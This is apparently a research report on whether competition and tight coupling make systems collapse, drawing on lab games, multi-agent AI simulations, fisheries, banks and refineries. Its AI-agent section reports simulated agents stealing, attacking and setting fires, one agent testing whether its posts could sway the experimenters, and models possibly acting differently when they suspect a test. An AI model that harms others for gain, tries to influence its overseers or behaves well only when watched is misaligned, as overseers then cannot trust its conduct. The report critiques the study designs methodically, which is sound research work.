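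Predicted total spending approaches the value of the prize but does not exceed it, so contestants do not lose money on average. They can collapse only if they spend more than the prize is worth. If four contestants spend 60 per cent more than the predicted 75, they spend 120 to win 100 and together lose 20 each round. If they started with 50 each and have no other income, their money runs out after about ten rounds. If the experimenter gave them a fresh budget every round, they could overspend by the same amount but never collapse. A contest experiment can therefore test this report's claim only if losses carry over from one round to the next.

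Competition between groups may even improve cooperation within them. Suppose two groups have four members each, and every member has 10 units to keep or contribute. Contributions are doubled and shared equally within the group. A contributor gets back only 0.5 for each unit, so selfish members keep everything and each ends with 10. Suppose the groups then compete, so that each unit contributed also takes 0.6 from every member of the other group and gives 0.6 to every member of the contributor's group. A contributor now gets back 1.1 for each unit, so everyone contributes everything. The transfers between the groups cancel out, and each person ends with 20.

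The same incentive can also ruin both groups. If each unit contributed produces nothing and only moves 1.1 from each rival to each teammate, it still returns 1.1 to its contributor. Everyone again contributes everything, the transfers cancel out, and everyone ends with nothing. Rivalry between groups encourages whatever helps a group win, so whether it helps overall depends on whether that activity produces anything. An experiment on this question should include both contributions that produce something and contributions that only transfer it.

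### Links, panic and delays

In the models of bank contagion, a bank fails when its losses exceed its capital. With human depositors, a bank can also fail because people fear that it will and withdraw their money. Suppose a bank has ten depositors and fails if more than three withdraw. A depositor who withdraws receives 8. One who stays receives 10 if the bank survives and nothing if it fails, so staying is worthwhile only if the chance of survival is at least 80 per cent.

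If a depositor thinks that each of the other nine has a 20 per cent chance of withdrawing, the bank's chance of surviving is 91 per cent, and the depositor should stay. If the depositor's estimate rises from 20 to 30 per cent, perhaps because another bank has failed, the chance of survival falls to 73 per cent and the depositor should withdraw. When all ten reason this way, the bank fails even if it lost nothing when the other bank failed.

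An experimenter could separate panic from losses by running each network of banks twice, once with people as depositors and once with a program that withdraws only when a bank's losses exceed its capital. The experimenter could also ask the human depositors what they expect the others to do before they choose, which would show whether fear spreads along the links between banks or through public news.

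Delays can also make a system unstable, even without rivals. Suppose a shop keeps 12 crates in stock and sells four a week, then demand rises permanently to eight a week. Each week the manager orders as many crates as were sold, plus however many the stock is short of 12. If orders arrive the following week, the stock dips to 8 and is back at 12 a week later.

If orders take three weeks to arrive instead, the same rule makes the stock swing widely. The manager sees the stock fall and orders 12, 16 and then 20 crates before any of the larger orders arrive. The stock falls to zero in the third week and reaches 32 in the seventh. The manager then stops ordering, runs out again, and builds up 40 crates by week 17, even though customers have bought exactly eight crates every week. A manager who counts the crates already on their way would order 20 crates once and then eight a week, and the stock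 would return to 12 in the fourth week.

Management courses use a longer version of this problem, called the beer game, in which several people along a supply chain order from one another. It can be used to test the coupling reading of the claim because the players have no need to compete. An experimenter can add competition by having two shops order from a factory that sometimes cannot supply both. The factory divides its stock equally in the weak competition condition and in proportion to the orders in the strong one. If the shops order 20 and 10 crates under the proportional rule and only 16 are available, they get about 10.7 and 5.3, so each shop has a reason to order more than it needs.

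The main design has four cells, which combine each of the two rules for sharing with a delivery delay of one week or three. The customers and factory are the same in every cell. The shops would start with a fixed amount of cash, pay for storage, lose money on unmet demand and close when their cash ran out. In the single-owner control, one person would order for both shops. A fixed delay is only one form of coupling, so a result from this game might not apply to networks of banks.

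Detecting the 20-point interaction in the earlier example would take 380 runs, or 760 participants with two people per run. Paying them would cost roughly $26,000 to $31,000 at the rates of pay and exchange in the Stockholm experiment, excluding staff and rooms. Groups of eight would require 3,040 participants.

### Limits particular to people

The stakes in these experiments are small. Participants in Stockholm earned about $20 on average from the shared stock. Some people who would never risk their livelihood might gamble with that sum out of curiosity, while others might give it up to get along with the group. Small stakes could therefore make collapse either more or less common than outside the laboratory. Raising the pay in some sessions would show whether collapse becomes more or less common as the stakes rise, but only up to the amounts the experimenter can afford.

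Ethical rules also prevent experimenters from financially ruining participants, who can normally lose only money that the experiment gave them. Someone who has lost it all can take further risks without losing any more money, which may encourage reckless play towards the end. Participants might feel the loss more if they had to earn their starting money through a dull task, but it would still be much less serious than losing a home or a business.

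Sessions are also short. The Stockholm groups took about an hour and a half and played roughly 14 periods each. If 20 groups all kept their resource for 14 periods, that would make 280 periods without a collapse, and by the rule of three the risk could still be about 1.1 per cent per period. At that rate, about two thirds of the groups would lose the resource within 100 periods. Short sessions also give people little time to set up the kinds of rules that communities develop over years.

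Knowing when a session will end can itself cause overuse. In the example with eight people, nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so everyone takes extra. This leaves less reason to protect the resource in the round before, and so on back to the start. However many rounds there are, the remaining rounds are never worth more than 72.5 to each person, so someone who takes two extra units gains 0.8 and loses at most 0.73. The safe outcome is no longer an equilibrium. Real people may not reason so far ahead, but many would notice that the last few rounds are different. Hiding the end, as Lindahl and colleagues did, reduces the problem, although participants can still guess it from how long they were asked to stay.

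Finally, participants' history may affect how much they cooperate. Lindahl and colleagues cite a study by Prediger and colleagues of farmers in Namibia and South Africa who share the same ethnic origin. The Namibians cooperated more in a resource game. Their grasslands are easier to damage permanently, and they have more experience of managing them together. Students who met that morning have no such experience and no reason to expect to deal with each other again. An experimenter could compare groups who already share a real resource with groups of strangers from the same place, since a result that appears only among strangers would be weak evidence about a community that has governed itself for generations.

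## Running the test with AI agents

Experimenters cannot ethically ruin human participants, but they can let an AI agent run out of money or energy and shut it down for good. An AI agent here is a program in which a language model reads a description of its situation, called a prompt, and chooses what to do next. Researchers published several experiments with groups of such agents in 2026, and in one, two simulated societies died out.

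### Five towns that differed only in their model

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five simulated towns with ten agents each and ran them for up to 15 days. Agents constantly lose energy, die if they run out, and must spend credits to recharge. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who vote on which agents deserve a grant. Agents can also give credits away, steal them, punch each other and set fire to buildings. In four of the towns, all ten agents used the same language model, with a different model in each town. The fifth town mixed the four models.

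Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a shorter account by the company behind the study, gives the number of crimes in each town:

| Model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (died out in about four days) |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (died out within seven days) |
| All four models | 352 | 3 |

For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues count 237 punches, thefts and fires, so the two accounts may define or count crimes differently.

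The other towns make it doubtful that crime caused the Grok town's extinction, although the headline of *Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026), an article in Fortune, puts the two side by side. The Grok town had roughly 45 crimes a day while it lasted, but so did the Gemini town, where no agents died. The GPT-5-mini town died out with almost no crime because its agents failed to do what they needed to survive. Agents in this simulation die only if their energy runs out or the others vote to remove them, so crime can kill only indirectly, for example when a thief takes the credits that the victim needed to recharge.

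All five towns had the same grants, rules and tools. Because the experiment did not vary competition or coupling, it does not test whether either one causes collapse. Changing the model may simultaneously change how aggressive the agents are, how readily they help each other and how reliably they remember to recharge. The results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal under these rules. They don't show whether the Grok agents would have lived longer if they had competed less or depended less on each other.

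Akkil and colleagues also do not say how many times they ran each town. They found similar overall outcomes across several runs of each, but their figures come from one run of each. Suppose that the Grok town died out every time and the Claude town never did. A split that complete would have a 10 per cent probability of arising by chance with three runs of each town, but less than 1 per cent with five.

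Their outcome labels are also inconsistent. They define collapse as fewer than half of the agents still working before the 15 days are over. Three of the five towns meet that definition, but only the Grok town gets the label. They classify the GPT-5-mini town as dysfunctional, which by their definition means the population is intact, although all ten of its agents died.

The mixed town comes closer to a useful treatment because it changes an agent's neighbours. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. However, the ten agents in each town have different jobs, and some of the jobs encourage conflict. In the mixed town, Gemini agents were the conflict mediator, who is told to "manufacture productive conflict", and the resource strategist,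 whose instructions include destabilising rivals. The Grok agents' rate may be lower partly because they no longer had these jobs. One could check this by comparing Grok agents in the same three jobs in both towns.

### Agents that share a limited resource

In the experiment by Johnson, seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that has room for between one and six of them. They use small language models that see only how many agents tried to use the resource in recent rounds. Each model predicts the next number, and a separate program turns the prediction into a probability, L, that demand will fit the capacity. Each agent also has a number p that determines how far it follows or opposes the prediction. It tries to use the resource with probability

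pL + (1 − p)(1 − L)

For example, if L is 0.7, an agent with p = 1 tries 70 per cent of the time and an agent with p = 0 tries 30 per cent of the time.

Johnson compared five kinds of groups, ranging from independent coin-flippers to agents that used different models, learned from experience and formed factions. When the resource had room for less than about half the agents, the coin-flippers overloaded it least often. When it had more room, the groups that combined different models with learning did best and hardly ever overloaded it. Johnson concludes that more sophisticated agents can make things worse when resources are scarce. But he had set the probability that each coin-flipper would try to use the resource at exactly the capacity divided by the number of agents. Their success shows the value of a well-chosen probability, and is only weak evidence that simpler AI agents are safer.

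Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, tested commercial models in groups of three or four in 43 runs. Larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds and smaller models in 53.8 per cent, though the runs also differed in other ways. For comparison, three agents sharing a resource with room for one would overload it in 25.9 per cent of rounds if each tried to use it at random a third of the time.

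That comparison is misleading because the agents had no particular reason to avoid overloads. An agent scored a point for using the resource when there was room and for staying away when there was an overload. With three agents and one place, an agent that uses the resource scores only if both others stay away, and an agent that stays away scores only if both others use it. If everyone uses the resource half the time, the two choices are equally good and overloads occur in half the rounds. Self-interested players could therefore overload the resource that often without making any mistakes.

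*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to varying competition. Five agents provided different services, such as producing images or computer code, on a shared server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each agent asked for two to eight units, and more power improved its work. If the total request, S, exceeded 20, the server multiplied every request by (20/S)².

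Under this rule, an agent always gets more by asking for the maximum. If all five agents ask for four units, each gets four. If one asks for eight instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. If the other four ask for eight, the fifth gets 2 by asking for eight and only 1.2 by asking for four. But when all five ask for eight, each gets 2, half of what each would get if they all asked for four.

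Huang and colleagues varied only the order of the goals in the prompt. One version put the agent's own work first, another put avoiding an overload first, and the third gave no order. They ran each version three times, with five rounds per run. The agents wasted the most power when their own work came first, but overloads occurred in all three versions. This suggests that competitive goals increase waste, as the models of shared resources predict.

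However, much of the damage comes from the server's rule. If the server had divided its 20 units in proportion to the requests, five agents asking for eight units each would have received four each, and nothing would have been wasted. Even under the actual rule, the system can't collapse totally, because the largest possible requests still leave ten units in use and the server resets each round. Whether this counts as a functional collapse depends on whether the threshold is above or below half of capacity.

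In another experiment, Huang and colleagues changed how the same agents coordinated. Three agents with incompatible social norms negotiated for ten rounds, and a fourth summarised their positions. In three runs where the fourth agent only summarised, agreement scores fluctuated and mostly stayed low, but in three where it also proposed compromises, they rose quickly and stayed high. This fits Critch's suggestion that changing the rules of interaction can matter more than changing the participants. But the fourth agent also produced the scores, so in the runs with compromises it was judging the results of its own proposals.

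Agents can damage each other through a shared service even without competing. *HiveMind* (2026) describes 11 coding agents that started at the same time and used the same connection to a language model. Three of them failed with connection errors. *HiveMind* attributes the failures to poor coordination and claims that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three. This is plausible, but confirming it would take repeated runs with both simultaneous and staggered starts.

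Groups can also fail by using too little of a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups in most of its exploratory conditions completed only about two of eight possible jobs, because they rarely used a service that had recovered. An experiment that counts only overloads would miss this kind of functional collapse.

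### Agents that can starve

Pasichnyk put 16 agents, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a grid where they could gather food, trade and attack each other. Every agent used up a fixed amount of food each turn, and Pasichnyk raised this amount from 2 to 7 units across the runs. Each level had one run except the lowest, which had two because of a configuration error.

The grid had eight sources of food that each produced three units per turn, or 24 in all. Dividing 24 by the cost of living gives the largest number of agents that even a perfect planner could feed indefinitely:

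| Food each agent needs per turn | Most agents the food could support | Agents alive at the end | Attacks | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 3 and 4 | 76 and 85 | 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 63 | 60 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | 61 | 60 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 39 | 58 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Some agents would therefore have starved eventually in every run, however well they cooperated. But fewer survived than the food could support, particularly at the lowest cost. Fighting or inefficient gathering may explain the gap. Runs without the option to attack, or with one model controlling all 16 agents, would help separate these explanations.

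The total number of attacks fell at higher costs, mainly because the agents died sooner. Attacks as a share of all actions fell much less, from about 12 per cent at the lowest cost to 9 per cent at the highest.

Pasichnyk also uses "collapse" in a different sense, to describe how the agents behave at very high costs, when they mostly move around in search of food and no longer trade. The word could therefore apply to a society in which every agent is still alive.

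In another run, agents competed to reproduce instead of to survive, and there were no attacks. Twelve of 19 agents were alive at the end, including some born during the run. Among the lizards, by contrast, competition for mates injured and killed females. But the run also used a smaller grid, different rules and fewer turns, so the change in competition may not explain the different outcome.

GovSim, a simulated lake that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows a more direct test because agents can permanently destroy their food supply. Rehm later used it and found that newer models do not reliably avoid starvation, even when fish are plentiful. GovSim would test the claim better if researchers kept the lake the same and varied how much the agents competed.

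### Problems particular to language models

Prompts can create the conflict an experiment is meant to detect. In Akkil and colleagues' towns, the intelligence specialist's instructions include taking what it can, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, with a note that violence is criminal. The first fight in the Grok town's published log was between the intelligence specialist and the conflict mediator. The Claude agents had the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the instructions were not enough to cause crime. But they may have made the differences between models look larger than they would with neutral prompts.

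An experimenter could write prompts that state only the rules and the goal, then repeat some runs with different wording. Mori and Johnson used prompts that gave their agents personalities such as cautious, optimistic or contrarian. They acknowledge that the wording of these prompts may partly explain the three types of behaviour they found.

Some models may also ignore an incentive that others follow. Huang and colleagues simulated a warehouse in which one agent fetched items and another packed them. The packing agent earned points for each task and lost points while idle. It took over some of the fetching in nine of ten runs when it used Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none when it used GPT-4o-mini. An experimenter therefore has to check for each model that agents respond to a change in competition.

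Agents that use the same model may also act alike because of their shared training. Suppose seven agents share a resource with room for five, and each uses it in five rounds out of seven on average. If they decide independently, they overload it in 36 per cent of rounds. If they always make the same decision, they overload it in 71 per cent. If there is room for only two agents and each uses the resource in two rounds out of seven, independent decisions overload it in 32 per cent of rounds and identical decisions in 29 per cent, but with identical decisions every overload involves all seven agents. Similarity between agents can therefore make failures more frequent, more severe or both.

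This similarity can look like coupling. If two agents both cut their reserves in round 12, one may have influenced the other, or both may have reasoned the same way from the same information. To find out, an experimenter could measure how similarly agents behave within a run, then compare that with agents from separate runs under the same conditions. Agents in separate runs cannot influence each other, so any similarity between them must come from their training, prompts or circumstances. Similarity within a run is evidence of coupling only if it exceeds the similarity between separate runs.

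Many of the games that researchers use also appear in language models' training data. Mori and Johnson's experiment is a version of the El Farol Bar problem, a well-known puzzle about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, and some of their prompts mention the bar. A model might repeat published advice about the puzzle instead of responding to the incentives. The same could happen in a game about a shared fishing lake, which is at least as familiar.

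Renaming the fish only partly solves the problem, because a model may still recognise the structure. A better check is to change the rules so that the familiar advice is wrong. For example, if the lake refills completely every night, agents lose by leaving fish in it, and those that still hold back are probably following a remembered lesson.

Agents may also realise that they are in an experiment. Emergence AI reports that one agent tested whether its public posts could influence the people running the simulation. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave differently in a real market.

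A fixed seed does not make these experiments repeatable. Pasichnyk used the same seed for both runs at the lowest cost of living, but the runs had different numbers of trades, attacks and survivors. The seed can fix where the food and agents start, but the language model still gives different answers. Experimenters therefore need to repeat runs with the same seed and also try different seeds. The towns in Emergence World also received live news and weather, which another team could reproduce only from a recording.

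Companies also withdraw models, sometimes before others can check the results. Akkil and colleagues, who used cheaper models instead of each company's best, promise to name the closest successor to any withdrawn model, but a successor may behave differently. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using models they can download and keep, as Johnson did. However, his models were tiny by current standards, with at most 410 million parameters, and only predicted the next number in a list. A practical compromise is to use at least one downloadable model alongside the newest commercial ones.

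Researchers often use a language model to judge what the agents did. Akkil and colleagues used one to look for deception, then checked its reports against the simulation's records. In the mixed town, they could confirm only 12 of the 28 reports. Some of the others were truthful accusations of theft or arson that the model had mistaken for lies. For a test of collapse, it is safer to use what the program records directly, such as who is alive and how much of the resource is left.

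### What a decisive experiment would add

None of the main experiments in this section varied both competition and coupling:

| Experiment | Agents | What varied | Runs | Total collapse possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkil and colleagues | 10 | Model | Several per town, one reported | Yes |
| Johnson | Mainly 7 | Capacity, diversity, learning and factions | 20 per simulated setting | No |
| Mori and Johnson | 3 or 4 | Mainly model size, capacity and personality | 43 in all | No |
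| Huang and colleagues, shared server | 5 | Order of goals in the prompt | 3 per version | No |
| Pasichnyk | 16 | Cost of living | 1 per level, 2 at the lowest | No, because the game stops when one agent is left |

Researchers have already varied competition and coupling separately. Hansen and colleagues changed whether agents worked for themselves or the group, and Ilami and Heydari changed how many others each agent could observe. A decisive experiment would vary both in a system that can collapse.

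The street with ten cafés would work well for this test, using the same four cells as before. Each AI agent would run a café, while an ordinary program would simulate the customers and the ovens. An agent that ran out of money would close permanently. Agents should also be able to buy spare stock, so that the experimenter can check whether they buy less under strong competition and whether that weakens the system.

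Two controls would help explain any collapse. In the first, a single agent would run all ten cafés. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison in a test of ambiguous requests. GPT-4o asked for clarification when it worked alone, but agents using the same model in a chain never did, so the failure was not simply a lack of ability. In the second control, simple programs with fixed rules for prices and stock would replace the AI agents. If their cafés collapsed just as often, the market's rules would be a more likely cause than anything specific to language models.

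The experimenter should run the full design separately with models from at least three developers. An interaction between competition and coupling that appears in all of them would be much stronger evidence than one that appears in a single model, even with the same total number of runs. Results that differed between models would show that the effect depends on the agents themselves and not only on how they interact. Under Critch's version of the claim, replacing the model should make little difference.

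Systems this small are fairly cheap to run with AI agents. Pasichnyk's 22 runs took about 25 hours and cost between $50 and $100. At the same cost per run, the 380 runs in the earlier example would cost roughly $900 to $1,700 for one model. The equivalent experiment with pairs of people would require at least $26,000 in payments. Newer models may cost more, and 15-day towns would certainly cost more. Experimenters could therefore use the café street to find the conditions under which systems collapse, then test a few of those conditions in larger and longer simulations.

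## Checking the result against fisheries, banks and refineries

In the experiments so far, the agents stood to lose only a few dollars, a culture dish or a simulated café. Fishing crews can lose their livelihoods and banks can fail, so researchers should also check whether competition has the same effects on them. Researchers cannot assign a fleet to a treatment, but governments sometimes change the rules of competition in one place but not another, and plants in the same industry differ in how tightly their parts depend on each other. Where records exist, researchers can compare the outcomes.

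### Comparing groups that nobody assigned at random

Suppose 100 fisheries adopt a rule that reduces competition and 100 others do not. Ten years later, 12 of the first group and 30 of the second are in collapse, a gap of 18 percentage points. If 10 and 20 were in collapse before the rule, the gap was already 10 points, so the estimated effect of the rule is the remaining 8 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

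The method removes any difference between the groups that stays the same over time, such as a richer stretch of sea, but not one that appears along with the rule. If the government also bought patrol boats the year it introduced the rule, the 8 points could be due to the boats.

The outcome can also influence who adopts the rule. Managers may act only after a terrible year, and the next year is usually better whatever they do. Or they may not bother to reform a fishery that has no fish left, so the reformed fisheries look healthier from the start. Random assignment prevents these problems, while comparing records can only make them less likely.

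### Fisheries that ended the race to fish

Many governments limit the total catch of a fishery and close the season once the fleet reaches it. Suppose the limit is 100 tonnes and ten boats each catch one tonne a day. The season lasts ten days and each boat catches 10 tonnes. If one boat buys an engine that doubles its daily catch, the season shrinks to about nine days, and that boat catches about 18 tonnes while the others catch about 9 each. If every boat buys the engine, the season lasts five days and each boat is back to 10 tonnes, but all ten have paid for engines.

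Catch shares remove the reason for this race by giving each boat, community or cooperative a fixed part of the total. A boat with the right to 10 tonnes catches no more fish with a faster engine. In the example, the fleet takes 100 tonnes with or without the race, so the race wastes money but does not by itself harm the stock. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) explains how a lack of secure shares can harm it. Crews without a secure share have little reason to look after the stock and tend to lobby for larger limits, whereas a share gains value when the fishery is well managed.

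To test this, they compiled records of 11,135 commercial fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest recorded catch up to then. This definition resembles functional collapse, except that the catch does not have to stay low.

Catch is an imperfect guide to the number of fish. A fishery that managers close to let the stock recover counts as collapsed, and one freak year can raise the record so high that ordinary years count as collapses. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may overcount collapses. They used it because no worldwide database of fish stocks existed, and they report that other thresholds left their conclusions unchanged or strengthened them.

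By 2003, about 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by this definition. Fisheries with catch shares had collapsed at about half the rate of the others. That suggests roughly 17 collapses among the 121 with catch shares, compared with about 33 if the rates had been the same.

One objection is that better-managed fisheries adopted shares first. Costello and colleagues respond that, before adoption became common in the late 1970s, the fisheries that would later adopt shares were heading towards collapse much as the others were. They also compared adopters with fisheries that shared their ecosystem or caught similar species, and compared each fishery with its own past.

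The matched comparisons are the most informative because they split the advantage of catch shares into two parts. One is a constant difference of about 7 percentage points, which could simply reflect which fisheries adopted shares. The other grows by about half a point with each year under catch shares. This roughly cancelled the worldwide trend, since collapse among other fisheries was rising by 0.54 points a year. Costello and colleagues regard this growing effect as the sign of a real benefit, and it is harder to explain by differences that existed before the fisheries adopted shares.

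Part of the benefit of catch shares may come from capping the catch and enforcing the cap, rather than from ending the competition for fish. Catch shares divide a total that scientists have set, so a fishery that had no limit gets one when it adopts them. The 11,000 other fisheries presumably include many without any effective limit. A sharper test would compare fisheries that all had the same kind of limit and differed only in whether crews owned shares of it.

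The 121 fisheries also lie in only ten marine ecosystems, and many share a regulator, so they are not independent cases. Suppose each ecosystem has 12 of them and outcomes within an ecosystem have a correlation of 0.2. They would then carry about as much information as 38 independent fisheries, by the formula for agents in the same run. The gap between 27 and 14 per cent would be a little over twice its standard error instead of about four times. The evidence would still favour catch shares, but less strongly.

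Costello and colleagues calculate that if every fishery had switched to catch shares in 1970, only 9 per cent would have been in collapse by 2003. This assumes that shares would work as well everywhere as in places such as Iceland, Alaska, New Zealand and Australia, where most of the adopters were. Shares do little to protect a fishery if nobody stops other boats from taking the fish.

In *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) tested whether shares slow the race at all, which is an earlier step in the argument. They matched 39 US fisheries that adopted shares with similar ones that did not and measured how far the catch spread out over the season. On average the race slowed. In *Slowing the race to fish*, they describe a few surprising exceptions in which shares made the season shorter. These tended to be the cheaper species in multispecies fisheries, perhaps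 because crews hurried through them to leave more time for the valuable ones.

This study comes closer to isolating competition, because the benefit it describes is earning more from the same amount of fish. But it measured the timing of the catch, not collapse. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a weaker race leads to fewer collapses, though neither tracked both the race and collapses in the same fisheries.

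One of the researchers writes in a summary for Sea Grant, a US government research programme, that critics complain large companies end up with the shares at the expense of small crews. If the critics are right, a rule that protects the fish stock could also move the fishery towards one winner.

Competition changed more clearly than coupling did. Coupling also loosened a little, because one boat's good day no longer shortened the season for the others, but all the boats still depended on the same stock. The fishery records are therefore evidence on whether competition raises the risk of collapse among agents that share a resource they can destroy, but not on whether the effect would be smaller if the agents depended less on each other.

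### Two theories about competing banks

Economists disagree about whether competition makes banks more likely to fail. One theory, associated with a 1990 paper by Michael Keeley, is that competition makes them reckless. A bank that fails loses its charter value, which is the value of the future profits its licence would bring.

Suppose a bank can make risky loans that have a 95 per cent chance of adding 4 to its profit and a 5 per cent chance of ruining it. The expected gain is 3.8. If the bank's future profits are worth 100, the expected loss is 5, so the bank will avoid the loans. If competition reduces those future profits to 50, the expected loss falls to 2.5, and the gamble becomes worthwhile. Deposit insurance makes matters worse, because depositors who will get their money back either way have no reason to avoid a reckless bank.

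The opposite theory, which John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló put forward in 2005, concerns the borrowers. Suppose a firm borrows 100 and can choose between a safe project that returns 120 and a risky one that returns 130 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the risky project fails, the firm goes bankrupt and pays nothing back. At an interest rate of 6 per cent, the safe project leaves the firm with 14 and the risky one with 12 on average, so it chooses the safe one. At 14 per cent, the figures are 6 and 8, so it chooses the risky one. A bank with few rivals can charge more interest, which may push its borrowers into riskier projects.

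Both mechanisms can operate at once. Competition that lowers interest rates may reduce the number of defaults, but it also reduces the interest income that serves as a reserve against them. A bank charging 14 per cent gets back all it lent even if 12 per cent of its borrowers repay nothing. At 6 per cent, it can absorb less than half as many defaults. Whether banks become safer overall depends on which effect is larger, and the answer may differ between mildly and highly competitive markets.

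### What the cross-country studies of banks found

Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013), in *Bank competition and stability*, found that the relationship between competition and bank stability varies widely between countries, as the theories would suggest. An increase in competition raised banks' fragility more where deposit insurance was more generous, as the charter-value theory would predict. The effect was also larger where regulators restricted banks to fewer activities, stock exchanges were better developed, lenders shared more information about borrowers, and the banking system was less fragile.

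VoxEU's *Bank competition and stability*, a column by the same researchers, notes that liberalisation seemed to coincide with more banking crises in the last two decades of the twentieth century, but says economists had not agreed on whether competition was to blame. In the World Bank's *Bank Competition and Stability*, Beck recalls arguing in a debate that banks' fragility depends more on regulation and supervision than on the degree of competition. Liberalisation usually changes oversight and competition at the same time, so the timing of the crises is not enough to separate their effects.

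In a later thesis at the University of Padua, which covers about 20,000 banks in 113 countries from 1996 to 2014, Vio finds that the relation between competition and stability is curved and that its shape depends on the country. A thesis is weaker evidence than a published study, but one would expect a curved relation if the two mechanisms pull in opposite directions.

One problem with many studies of this kind is how they measure competition and safety. A common measure of safety, the Z-score, is the sum of a bank's capital and profit, both as a percentage of its assets, divided by how much its profit usually varies. If two banks each have capital of 8 per cent and profits that vary by 1 point, but one earns 2 per cent and the other 1 per cent, their scores are 10 and 9. A common measure of market power, how far a bank's prices exceed its costs, also rises with profit. These studies may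 therefore find a link between market power and safety partly because both measures rise with profit.

The second problem is that crises change the number of banks. If a crisis closes half the banks in a country, the next ten years may be calm because the weak banks are gone and regulators are stricter. A researcher who studied only those years would see few banks and few failures, and might credit the lack of competition for the stability.

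Even perfect measures of each bank's safety would not show whether the system is safe. Banks that hold the same loans can all fail together, yet their individual safety scores would be no worse than if they held different loans.

In these studies, competition varied between countries and over time, but nobody deliberately varied how closely the banks depended on each other. Beck and colleagues do test for interaction effects, but between competition and a country's rules and institutions. Of their five conditions, the fragility of the whole system is the closest to coupling. If fragile systems were the tightly coupled ones, their result would count against the joint reading, since competition did more damage where fragility was low. That is a big assumption, because a banking system can be fragile for many reasons, including thin capital and bad loans.

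### Measuring complexity and coupling in refineries

Frederick Wolf made the clearest attempt to test Perrow's theory of accidents quantitatively, in a study of petroleum refineries. According to Sammarco's *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Wolf described each refinery as a set of processing units joined by pipes, with points where operators monitor or control flow, pressure and temperature. From these he calculated an index of complexity, which represents the largest number of different states the refinery could be in.

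The number of possible combinations grows quickly as parts are added. Ten valves that are each open or shut can be in 1,024 combinations, and twenty can be in more than a million. No operator can have seen more than a small fraction of them, so Perrow expected some combinations to surprise everyone.

Refineries that were both highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material and more fires and explosions. Sammarco sees this as support for Perrow, but notes that the index applies only to refineries and that the test covered only one narrow class of accidents.

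A refinery with more units and pipes has more places to leak, so a fair comparison has to allow for size. If each kilometre of pipe leaks once in ten years, a refinery with 50 kilometres has five leaks a year and one with 100 kilometres has ten, even if no two failures ever interact. A leak from one corroded pipe is also not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because it involves only one failure. To test his explanation, researchers would have to examine how each accident happened as well as count the accidents.

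*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) examines what might tighten the coupling. In a sample of 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997, a refinery's resources were related to how often it accidentally released hazardous substances. Chance alone would produce so strong a relation about 1 per cent of the time. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the chemistry of refining.

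If competition reduces those budgets, it could cause accidents by tightening the coupling, as on the street where the café owners got rid of their freezers. But Wolf found only a link between resources and releases, which does not show that competition left some refineries with less to spend. Age or bad management could leave a refinery short of money and also make it leak more. Complexity and coupling varied in these studies, but Wolf did not compare levels of competition.

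### Whether the categories can be measured

Critics have long objected that Perrow's categories are vague. Sammarco cites a 1999 critique by Andrew Hopkins, who complained that the concepts were ill-defined and that there were no criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. Perrow placed about two dozen kinds of system on a chart, from junior colleges to nuclear plants, using judgement rather than measurement. Someone who already knows which systems have had disasters can easily judge those to be the complex and tightly coupled ones.

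Sammarco tried to fix this by drawing a system as a diagram and counting features of the diagram, such as the number of independent paths from start to finish. Each dot in the diagram is a part, and an arrow between two dots means that one part depends on the other. Four parts in a simple chain have one path, while four parts with more arrows between them may have five.

He then tested whether the counts relate to how people experience a system. Thirty-two volunteers operated a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting control system, half starting with each. The volunteers found the more complex version less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of the 15 features he counted were related to these ratings. This supports the first half of Perrow's account, that complexity makes a system hard to understand, though a lighting simulation cannot show that disasters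 follow. Counting features also lets experimenters measure complexity before the first run, when they do not yet know which systems will fail.

### Dangerous organisations with few accidents

Another objection comes from researchers who studied what they call high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work but rarely have a disaster. Their cases include two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, electricity grid management and firefighting teams. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the practices they credit for this record, such as backup channels for communication and decisions, authority for the people closest to a danger, constant training, and learning from near misses. If such practices prevent disasters in complex and tightly coupled systems, Perrow was wrong to call accidents there inevitable.

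Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers are not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit what passes between them and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the aircraft elsewhere. On this view, the good safety record of these systems supports Perrow, because designers achieved it by loosening the coupling.

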